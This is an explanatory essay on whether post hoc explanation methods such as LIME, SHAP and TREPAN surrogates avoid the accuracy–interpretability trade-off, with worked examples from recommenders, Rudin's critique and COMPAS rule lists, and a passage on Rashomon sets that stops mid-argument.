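# Does post hoc explanation escape the accuracy–interpretability trade-off?

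## Two ways to make a predictive model understandable

A predictive model is a function that takes known facts about a case, called features, and returns an estimate of something unknown, such as whether a patient will recover or how many stars a viewer will give a film. In machine learning, an algorithm finds this function by searching a large family of candidates, the model class, for one that fits past cases with known outcomes. This search is called training. A flexible model can fit its training cases by more or less memorising them, so developers check the finished model on held-out data, which are cases not used in training. A model's accuracy is how well its predictions agree with the true outcomes in the held-out data.

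A model can be accurate on held-out data and still be unsafe to use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma than to others. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away. More held-out data from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but someone who could see what the model had learned about asthma might have noticed the problem.

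Developers can make a predictive model understandable in two ways. They can train only models that a person can read, such as a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree, or an additive model, whose prediction is a sum of one curve per feature. Such a model is interpretable by design because the model people read is the one that makes the prediction. Alternatively, developers can train whatever model predicts best, even if it is a black box, meaning that a person cannot follow its computation because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. They then produce a separate account of the model, called a post hoc explanation, without changing the model.

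The first way is much older. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace it to the linear regressions of Gauss and Legendre in the early nineteenth century, and date the boom in explanation methods to around 2015. Many of those methods build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box. A global surrogate imitates it for all inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only for inputs close to a particular one. LIME, one of the best-known methods, fits a local surrogate, while SHAP divides a single prediction among the features.

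### A matrix factorisation and a set of rules

Recommendation gives a small example of both courses. The starting point is a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most of its cells are empty, since any one person rates only a small share of the films. Matrix factorisation is a way of predicting the missing entries. In the version that Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe, training gives every user and every film a vector, a short list of numbers. The prediction is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. A user at (1.2, 0.3) and a film at (0.9, 0.5) give

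1.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.08 + 0.15 = 1.23.

If the number is the difference from the film's average rating, and that average is 3 stars, the model predicts 4.23 stars for this user.

Training adjusts the vectors to minimise the squared error on known ratings, plus a penalty on large entries that discourages memorising. One common method goes through the ratings one at a time and adjusts both vectors slightly to reduce the error. Suppose the user's true departure was 1.5, so the prediction was 0.27 too low. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty, the vectors move to about (1.224, 0.314) and (0.932, 0.508). Their dot product is 1.30, slightly closer to 1.5. Repeated over millions of ratings, this method worked very well. Koren and colleagues were on the team that won the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings, and most of the hundred-odd predictors in their winning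 entries were variants of matrix factorisation. The same technique can fill gaps in a knowledge base, a store of facts about people, places and things.

Part of the prediction is easy to read because Koren and colleagues add separate terms for each user's and each film's general tendency. If the average rating is 3.7, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe is a harsh critic who rates films 0.3 below average, these terms give an estimate of 3.9 for Joe's rating of *Titanic*. They form an additive model, which on its own would rank the films in the same order for everybody. An additive model cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Personal taste is an interaction between user and film, so the full model uses a dot product to represent it.

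The dot product is also the part that is hard to interpret. Real systems use perhaps 20 to 100 entries per vector, and nobody assigns them meanings. Some still have a recognizable meaning, such as the first entry in the Netflix data, which ranged from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads. Koren and colleagues write that others may be "completely uninterpretable". There is a mathematical reason not to expect much meaning in the entries. Applying the same rotation to all the user and film vectors leaves every dot product and the penalty unchanged, so the ratings alone do not determine one set of axes. In *Explainable Recommendation*, Zhang and Chen (2020) conclude that it is hardly acceptable to tell users that they are seeing an item because its score was higher.

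Association rules are about as different from this as a recommender can be. Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, introduced them for supermarket receipts, with the example that 90% of transactions containing bread and butter also contain milk. For films, take ten users. Five watched X, five watched Y, and four watched both. The rule "those who watched X tend to watch Y" then has three scores:

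- Its support is 0.4, because four users in ten watched both films.
- Its confidence is 0.8, because four of the five who watched X also watched Y.
- Its lift is 1.6, which is the confidence of 0.8 divided by the 0.5 of all users who watched Y.

Lift is included because confidence alone misleads when the second film is popular, a problem that *A Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules* describes. If eight of the ten users had watched Y, including four of the five who watched X, confidence would still be 0.8. But lift would fall to 1, because users who watched X would be just as likely to have watched Y as users overall.

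Such rules can be used in either way. A developer can compute them from what people watched, which gives a recommender that competes with the matrix factorisation, or from the matrix factorisation's own recommendations, which gives a surrogate for it. The rules look the same, but a confidence of 0.8 describes viewers' behaviour in the first case and the model's behaviour in the second.

### Accuracy, fidelity and interpretability

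Those two uses of a rule call for different tests, and much of the argument over explanation comes from confusing them. Accuracy is how often the rule's predictions match outcomes, while fidelity is how often they match the black box's outputs, whether or not those are right. If a black box is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a surrogate agrees with it on 95, the surrogate could be right on anything from 85 to 95, depending on whether the five disagreements fall on cases the black box got right or wrong. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would reproduce all ten of the black box's errors.

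Accuracy has standard measures, and which one applies depends on the task:

- AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- R² is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average.
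- Hit rate is the share of users whose held-out item appears in the top ten (or some other number) of their recommendations.
- Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by the position of the first right answer; answers in first, second and fourth place give (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58.

Fidelity to a model's outputs is just as easy to measure, but people usually also want an explanation to be right about how the model works. Matching outputs doesn't guarantee this, because two models can agree on every case in a dataset yet compute their answers differently. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call this broader quality descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation captures the relationships that the model has learned. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers explanations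 that pick out important features or passages. Calling one faithful means that it is judged against the model's behaviour, but doesn't specify what the explanation claims or how strictly the claim must hold. On this view, there is no single right measure of faithfulness, and the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for.

Interpretability is harder again, because it concerns what a person can grasp. Lipton argues that the word covers several distinct properties:

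- Simulatability: a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. That is feasible for a linear model with 20 parameters and not for one with a thousand.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it settles on a single solution.
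- Post hoc interpretability: something useful can be said about a prediction without revealing how the model reached it. Lipton observes that this is the only kind humans have.

A model can have one of these properties without another. A long enough rule list is no easier to simulate than a neural network. A linear model can lose decomposability if its features are heavily engineered. Its weights can also be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Matrix factorisation does fairly well on simulatability, because someone with a pencil could work out any one prediction in an hour or so, even with 100 entries per vector, and much faster with 20. But it lacks decomposability, because the numbers do not stand for anything the person knows.

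Models can't be ranked on a single scale, because there are several properties to compare and no agreed way to weight them. Molnar and colleagues add that there is nothing to check a score against. A prediction can be compared with the true outcome, but nobody knows what the true explanation looks like, so researchers use proxies such as the number of features a model uses or how well people can work through it in their heads. The ranking also depends on the audience. Murdoch and colleagues make relevance to a particular audience a third requirement, alongside predictive and descriptive accuracy, since a patient, a doctor and a statistician may each want something different from the same model. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) still builds on these three requirements.

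Some researchers do propose formal definitions. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call a function interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs in familiar terms, would reason to the same outputs. This definition is sensible, but it is still far from a measure of interpretability. It depends on the user, and checking it directly means going through every possible input. A ten-by-ten grid of black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 10³⁰, so Barbiero and colleagues need further assumptions to make the check practical. Others doubt that a universal mathematical definition will ever exist. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) reports this view and tries to rebut it.

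### What the trade-off claims

The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is the claim that a model must give up predictive accuracy to become easier to understand. A much-copied chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, draws it as a downward slope. Without a measure of interpretability the slope has no horizontal axis, which might seem to end the discussion. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, found a way round this. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone can sort models into acceptable and unacceptable, without looking at the training data. Let H be the full class of models, R the subset that passes, and L(h) the expected loss of model h, meaning its average error on new cases. Then

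min L(h) over h in H ≤ min L(h) over h in R.

Every model in R is also in H, so the best model in H is at least as good as the best in R. This doesn't establish the slope on the chart, because the two can be equally good. People disagree about how large the gap is in practice.

The inequality compares the best models in each class, but training does not usually find the best model, because the sample is finite and a larger class has more ways to fit its accidents. A trained model's loss is therefore the best loss in its class plus a shortfall due to limited data. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best model in H errs on 8% of cases and the best in R on 10%. With a few hundred examples, training might reach 13% error in H and 11% in R, making the readable model more accurate. With millions of examples, both shortfalls nearly vanish, and the model from H is more accurate by about two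 points. Dziugaite and colleagues bound the shortfall by a quantity that shrinks like the square root of d/m, where m is the number of examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. So one study can find readable models more accurate and another can find them less accurate, and both can be right.

The inequality also requires R to be a subset of H. Association rules are not a special case of matrix factorisation, so no theorem establishes which of the two should predict better, and the only way to find out is to compare them on held-out data.

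Requiring a readable model can also increase the computing time needed for learning. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a formula that predicts "yes" if every condition in at least one of three lists holds. Such a formula is easy enough to read, but even when one fits the data perfectly, no efficient method can reliably find a good one unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Learning becomes easy if the program can instead output one long list of conditions, each built from three simple ones. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 64,000 such triples, so the list may be far too long to read.

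Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, frames the practical question of whether interpretability reduces accuracy in terms of the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. The set usually contains more than one model, and these can differ greatly in form. Interpretability requires giving up accuracy only if none of them is readable. When it does, *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) proposes measuring the loss as a curve showing the best accuracy available at each level of a chosen interpretability score.

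Researchers disagree about how large the gap usually is. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off contentious and reports the sceptics' view that it is sound in theory but seldom seen in practice. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes organisations as choosing between a post hoc explainer and an "interpretability tax" on accuracy, but argues that this choice is not fundamental. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Standard Interpretable Model* and call the trade-off an artefact of model design. These objections are that the gap is small or that better design can close it, and both are consistent with the inequality.

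Post hoc explanation avoids the trade-off only if nobody insists on a good explanation. Fazelpour notes that many explanation methods work on any model, so using them does not shrink the class that training may search, and no accuracy is lost. But Dziugaite and colleagues point out that R could also be the set of models that some simple surrogate imitates closely. Someone who accepts a black box only if it comes with a high-fidelity surrogate has therefore restricted the class, and the inequality still applies.

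## The case for explaining a fixed model after training

The argument for post hoc explanation takes the model as finished. Developers have trained it, checked it on held-out data, and do not intend to change it. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Explaining the model does not change it, so it stays as accurate as it was.
2. The explanation is simple enough for a person to read.
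3. Therefore the model and its explanation, taken together, are accurate and interpretable.

In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2025) describes a popular response to worries about black boxes in medicine, which is to hope that better explanation methods will make medical AI more interpretable without reducing its accuracy. *Improving Explanations* notes that methods such as LIME and SHAP can explain a model "without impacting classification accuracy".

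Explaining a model after training does not change its accuracy. An explainer runs the model or reads its past outputs without changing its parameters, so the model's held-out predictions stay the same. The developer can also easily make the explanation readable by choosing its form and limiting its length.

But the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a hospital's explainer printed "because of the patient's age" beside every prediction. Accuracy would not change and anyone could read the explanation, but doctors would learn almost nothing from it about a model that uses fifty features. The argument also requires the premise that people who read the explanation will understand the model, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

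Defenders accept that a readable explanation is usually an approximation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines an explanation model as any interpretable approximation of the original model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, acknowledges that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. LIME instead aims for local fidelity, which means that the explanation matches the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

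Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an approximation can help people understand a model. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those reasons anyway. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. On this view, doctors who can predict how a change in the inputs would change the output have some causal understanding of the system, even if the explanation does not reproduce its reasoning. This seems right, but only for explanations that lead to correct predictions, and an approximation can also mislead people about what would happen if the inputs changed. *Data over dialogue* makes the related objection that post hoc methods add uncertainty, because a doctor who doubts the output now has to wonder about the explanation too.

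### Reasons to keep the explanation separate

Accuracy is only one of the reasons for separating the two. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue for methods that treat any model as a black box and need nothing from it except its outputs on chosen inputs. They claim several kinds of freedom for developers who use such methods:

- Any model: developers can use whatever the task needs. For judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, they argue, the vocabulary alone is too large for a short list of rules to be accurate.
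- Any form of explanation: one user in their example found 41 rules overwhelming, while another patiently worked through 29,050. A separate explanation can be long for one reader and short for another, whereas the size of a readable model usually has to be fixed before training.
- Any vocabulary: a model may represent words as vectors of numbers, which makes even a linear model unreadable. The explanation can use the words themselves. In the same way, an explanation of a matrix factorisation can refer to films the user has watched instead of entries in a vector.
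- Any later replacement: if a better model comes along, developers can swap it in and users keep the kind of explanation they know. They can also compare two very different models in the same format.

The freedom to choose any model matters only as far as readable models are less accurate, which is disputed. The other reasons would still matter somewhat if a readable model predicted just as well. For example, a bank that replaces its model every year might prefer not to retrain its staff each time.

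Ribeiro and colleagues also describe weaknesses in the approach. A complex model may use a feature differently in different cases, so local explanations can be inconsistent and may not give an understanding of the whole model. Some legal or ethical rules may require an exact explanation. People can also act on what they have learned more easily when the model is open to inspection. One of their examples is work that injects logical rules into a matrix factorisation.

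### Extracting a tree from a network

Post hoc explanation predates its current popularity. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained neural network. TREPAN can query the network on any input, and it trains the tree on the network's outputs instead of the true outcomes.

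In ordinary tree-building, each split divides the training cases, so the lower splits rest on very few of them. TREPAN solves this problem by generating extra cases that satisfy all the conditions above a split and querying the network for their labels, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing the split. It extends the tree where it expects to gain the most fidelity to the network. It estimates this gain by multiplying the share of cases that reach a branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and network disagree. A split may be a condition such as "at least two of these three statements are true".

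Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 splits because a tree that imitates a network very closely may have to be so large that nobody can read it. The network keeps its accuracy, but there is still a trade-off between how faithfully the tree imitates the network and how easy the tree is to read.

### LIME

LIME keeps the explanation short by asking less of it. The surrogate has to imitate the model only near one input x. Formally, the explanation is the surrogate g, from a class G of simple models, that minimises

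L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the black box, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, π gives more weight to inputs closer to x, and Ω measures how complex g is. For a linear surrogate, Ribeiro and colleagues carry this out as follows:

1. Describe x by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of an image. Each part gets a 1 if it is present and a 0 if it is absent.
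2. Create thousands of variants of x by removing parts at random.
3. Run the black box on every variant z and record its output f(z).
4. Weight each variant by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Choose at most K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and fit their weights by least squares. The limit K plays the role of Ω.

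Take the sentence "This is not bad." With invented figures, suppose a black box gives it a positive-sentiment score of 0.9. The score is 0.4 without "bad", 0.2 without "not", and 0.5 without either. Suppose also that σ makes each removed word halve a variant's weight. If each of the four versions enters the regression once, the best linear fit is

0.14 + 0.43 × (not) + 0.23 × (bad).

Adding "bad" raises the score when "not" is present, which fits its positive weight, but adding "bad" to "This is" lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.2. A sum of one weight per word cannot represent this interaction. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained a real neural network's prediction for this sentence, "not" and "bad" also received positive weights.

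The two weights also depend on the size of the neighbourhood, even though the black box stays the same. Shrinking the neighbourhood moves them towards 0.7 and 0.5, while widening it moves them towards 0.3 and 0.1.

The choice of parts also matters. A list of image patches cannot show that a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned. With tables of numbers, the variants can be impossible. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) added random noise to census records and found that about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that a capital gain cannot be negative. A surrogate fitted to such variants partly describes how the model behaves on impossible records.

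Even so, a rough explanation can reveal something that held-out accuracy misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy was 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored only 88.6% on the held-out posts but 69.0% on the web pages. This is good evidence that explanations can be useful, but the improvement came from training a different model, since explaining the original classifier would not have changed its accuracy.

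### SHAP

SHAP also explains one prediction by giving each feature a number, but it starts from a rule for sharing credit. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With no features known, this is the average prediction. With all of them known, it is the actual prediction f(x). For a model with M features, feature i receives its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory:

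φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The last bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the set S. The factorials give the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in the output from adding feature i when features join one at a time in random order.

In the film-review example, let a removed word count as unknown, so that the starting value is 0.5. If "not" joins first, it changes the score from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1. If it joins after "bad", it changes the score from 0.2 to 0.9, a change of +0.7. The average is 0.3. For "bad" the two changes are −0.3 and +0.5, with an average of 0.1. Adding these to the starting value gives

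0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9,

which is exactly the model's output. This always happens, because in any ordering the changes lead from the average prediction to the actual one. Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have it along with two other properties. One is that a missing feature gets zero. The other, consistency, is that a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Computing the values exactly can take 2^M sets, over a million for 20 features, so Lundberg and Lee also show how to estimate them with a weighted regression like LIME's.

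Local accuracy is a narrower guarantee than its name suggests. It concerns one input, and the same attributions may be a poor guide to what happens when that input changes:

| Version of the sentence | Black box | LIME's linear fit | Sum of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| "bad" removed | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| "not" removed | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Both removed | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

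For the original sentence, SHAP matches the model's score exactly and LIME is slightly off. When either word is removed, SHAP is far off and LIME is closer. Lundberg and Lee do not claim that SHAP values predict the effect of removing a word, but someone who read them that way would be badly misled.

The uniqueness theorem also leaves open what it means for a feature to be unknown. Suppose a loan model uses only income, and in the data everyone's spending rises and falls exactly with income. The average score is 0.5 and one applicant scores 0.8. If the explainer replaces unknown features with values from other people at random, income gets +0.3 and spending gets 0. If it infers unknown features from the known ones, each gets +0.15, because either feature is enough to determine the other. Both sets of attributions, added to the average, give 0.8. The first describes what the model computes,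 while the second describes what an observer can learn about the score from each feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these choices and note that the two versions agree only when features are independent. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that users should report theirs.

### Three ways to use an explanation

Whether a post hoc explanation preserves accuracy also depends on how people use it. They can show it beside the model's output, act only on outputs that the explainer covers, or let the surrogate make the predictions. Only the first is certain to preserve the model's accuracy, because the model still handles every case. Even this doesn't guarantee that people who read the output will decide accurately.

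When some explanations are poor, an organisation may want to act only on predictions that are adequately explained, but doing so changes the system. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest displaying an explanation only when it is accurate to the black box. Their later method, Anchors, explains predictions with rules instead of linear models. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes these explanations as having a well-defined boundary. Predictions outside that boundary have no explanation, so an organisation following this policy would not use them.

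Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. The explainer covers 700 of them, and the model is right on 650 of those, or 93%. The organisation could truthfully say that its explained predictions are more accurate than the model as a whole. But someone still has to decide the other 300 cases, on which the model was right 250 times. If the fallback is right on 210 of them, the total drops to 860, or 86%. An expert who did better than the model on those cases would raise the total. A recommender that drops every film it cannot explain faces the same problem, because it has to fill the gaps in its list with something else.

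Letting the surrogate make the predictions gives people a model they can read in full, and its accuracy is then what counts. Fidelity puts limits on that accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, whenever the surrogate and the black box disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the black box's accuracy, d the share of cases on which they disagree, and c the share on which the surrogate corrects the black box. The surrogate gains c and loses d − c, so its accuracy is

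a + c − (d − c) = a − d + 2c.

Since c lies between 0 and d, the surrogate's accuracy lies between a − d and a + d. With a = 90% and d = 5%, the range is 85% to 95%, as in the earlier example. If d exceeds the black box's error rate, the upper end is lower, because the surrogate cannot correct more errors than the black box makes.

Craven and Shavlik report figures that show where real surrogates fall in this range. They also trained trees directly on the data with two standard algorithms, and the last column gives the better result.

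| Task | Network accuracy | Fidelity of extracted tree | Possible accuracy of extracted tree | Its actual accuracy | Best tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 94.1% | 78.6–90.4% | 81.8% | 74.6% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 85.7% | 76.3–95.1% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 92.4% | 86.5–98.3% | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 95.9% | 88.1–96.3% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

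All four extracted trees are 1.4 to 3 points less accurate than their networks. On heart disease, the formula implies that the tree corrected the network on 1.6% of patients and introduced new errors on 4.3%. One would expect this of a simpler imitation, since the network is usually right where the two differ. But the extracted trees beat the trees trained directly on every task, so imitating a network was a good way to train a readable model. For protein-coding DNA, the extracted tree was also smaller, with 10 splits compared with 155 for the tree from one of the standard algorithms.

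Imitation can also make a readable model worse. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but scored only 0.67 against the true costs. The network scored 0.87, and a linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78. A surrogate that matched this network equally well could score anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.99 on the true costs if the network's predictions vary about as much as those costs. Eshbaugh's result is probably an extreme case, though. If the linear fits were close to optimal, the scores imply that about 85% of the network's squared error was linear in the features, and good training should have removed that error.

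Developers who mean to use the surrogate can avoid some of this loss by training it on the true outcomes. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, did so for motor insurance, where regulators expect to see how a company sets its prices. Their method uses the black box to decide how to group the values of each feature, such as drivers' ages, and which interactions to include. It then fits and tunes a table-like linear model on the actual claims. On six insurance portfolios, the result came close to the black box and beat simpler linear and tree surrogates. Because the insurer would set prices with this readable model, it has to test the model's accuracy on held-out claims rather than rely on the black box's score.

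## The case for models that are interpretable from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations usually do not need black box models for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She claims that post hoc explanations of black boxes are unreliable, and that a readable model would often have been just as accurate. The second claim matters more for the choice between the two approaches. Even a fairly good explanation of a black box is a poor substitute for a readable model that is just as accurate, but people may have to accept imperfect explanations if the readable model is much less accurate.

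### Must explanations be wrong?

By "explanation", Rudin means a surrogate. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the explanation gives the same output as the black box for every input, people can use the explanation and discard the black box.
2. If it does not, it is wrong about the black box for some inputs.
3. Users who cannot tell which inputs those are cannot know whether to trust the explanation, and so cannot trust the black box either.

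Her example is an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, and is therefore wrong a tenth of the time.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because anyone who can run both models can see which cases fall in the 10% where their outputs differ. But comparing outputs cannot show whether the two models produce matching outputs in the same way. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Since race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, it could receive a weight in a linear model only because the model fits those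 two badly. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Defenders of post hoc methods can reply that an explanation does not have to cover the whole model to be useful. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) say that each method gives insight into specific aspects of a model, and that users should choose one to suit a stated goal. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict a random number from 20 features unrelated to it. SHAP showed that the model relied on several of the features. The researchers also shuffled each feature's values and measured how much the error on held-out data rose, which showed that none of the features improved the model's predictions. Both results were right, because a model can use a feature that doesn't help it predict.

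Rudin's argument also fails for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse a decision, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan". Running the model once with the lower debt shows whether this is true. Rudin treats these explanations separately and objects instead that there may be several such changes, and that the lender doesn't know whether a particular applicant would find it easier to save money or get a better-paid job.

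An explanation must be wrong only if it claims to describe the whole model in a simpler form. Narrower statements can be exactly true, but people may read too much into them. Molnar and colleagues also warn that the methods themselves don't show when something is wrong.

Some of Rudin's other objections would apply even to a perfect explanation. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, independently of one another, about 73% of forms will have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, which is hard without knowing how the score works, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the score leaves it out.

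### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's second claim concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something, such as age or number of arrests. On such data, she says, logistic regression and short rule lists often predict about as well as neural networks. Her main example comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, who trained a model on ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida. This is the entire model:

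- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

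With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS cannot try every possible list, so it builds lists one rule at a time and abandons any beginning that cannot lead to the best list. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.36, and a two-rule beginning already misclassifies 35% of all cases. Later rules cannot undo those mistakes, because the first rule that fits a case decides it. Every list with that beginning therefore scores at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, and CORELS can discard them all. When no beginnings remain, the best list found is provably the best possible on the training data. For the Broward County data, this took less than a minute.

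Angelino and colleagues found that rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. According to Rudin, a three-rule list and COMPAS also had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. The lists also matched the accuracy of random forests, which combine many decision trees.

This is good evidence that courts gain little accuracy from keeping the score secret. It is weaker evidence about complex models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison with random forests is better evidence about the trade-off. A readable model can still be unfair, but anyone can inspect its rules and dispute them.

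Even a short list does not fully explain its own predictions. Working down the list for a 30-year-old with five prior offences shows that the person is not a man aged 18 to 20, is not someone aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, and has more than three priors. Only the last fact matters, because this list predicts an arrest for everybody with more than three priors. That is easy to see here, but *No silver bullet* argues that people cannot generally find such minimal explanations by inspecting a tree or a list, so readable models need computed explanations as well. A program can compute these exactly and quickly for trees and lists, so the objection does not justify approximate explanations of black boxes.

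### The Rashomon set argument

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", and Rudin suspects it is the reason accurate, readable models exist in so many fields.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea precise. Let L̂(h) be the average error of model h on the training data, and let ĥ be the model in the class H with the smallest such error. For a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

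all h in H with L̂(h) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + θ.

If the best model is wrong on 28% of the training cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on 29% or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of H that belongs to the set.

Models in the set can work very differently. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model to predict loan defaults. The data came from a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. The last three columns give the rise in each model's error measure when the researchers scrambled one feature.

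| Model | Held-out accuracy | External risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The first two are black boxes and the last is readable. Their accuracies differ by less than the variation between test samples, but they depend on different features. Even a perfect explanation of the boosted trees would therefore be a poor guide to what predicts default in general. A decision tree with only seven leaves was also about 72% accurate.

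The argument that a large Rashomon set probably contains a readable model has two versions, the first based on counting. Suppose H contains 100,000 models, 1% of them are good, and someone picks 526 at random before seeing any data. The chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. If only 0.1% were good, the chance would be about the same with 5,156 picks. So if readable models were distributed randomly through H, a few hundred or a few thousand of them would almost certainly include a good one. But readable models share a particular form, so it could be that none of them is good, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the random draw is artificial.

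The second version replaces chance with closeness:

1. Measure the distance between two models by how much their outputs differ, and assume that models with similar outputs have similar errors.
2. Assume that every model in the Rashomon set has a readable model within some small distance δ.
3. Fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible inside the set.
4. Each ball contains a readable model, so the set contains at least as many readable models as balls.

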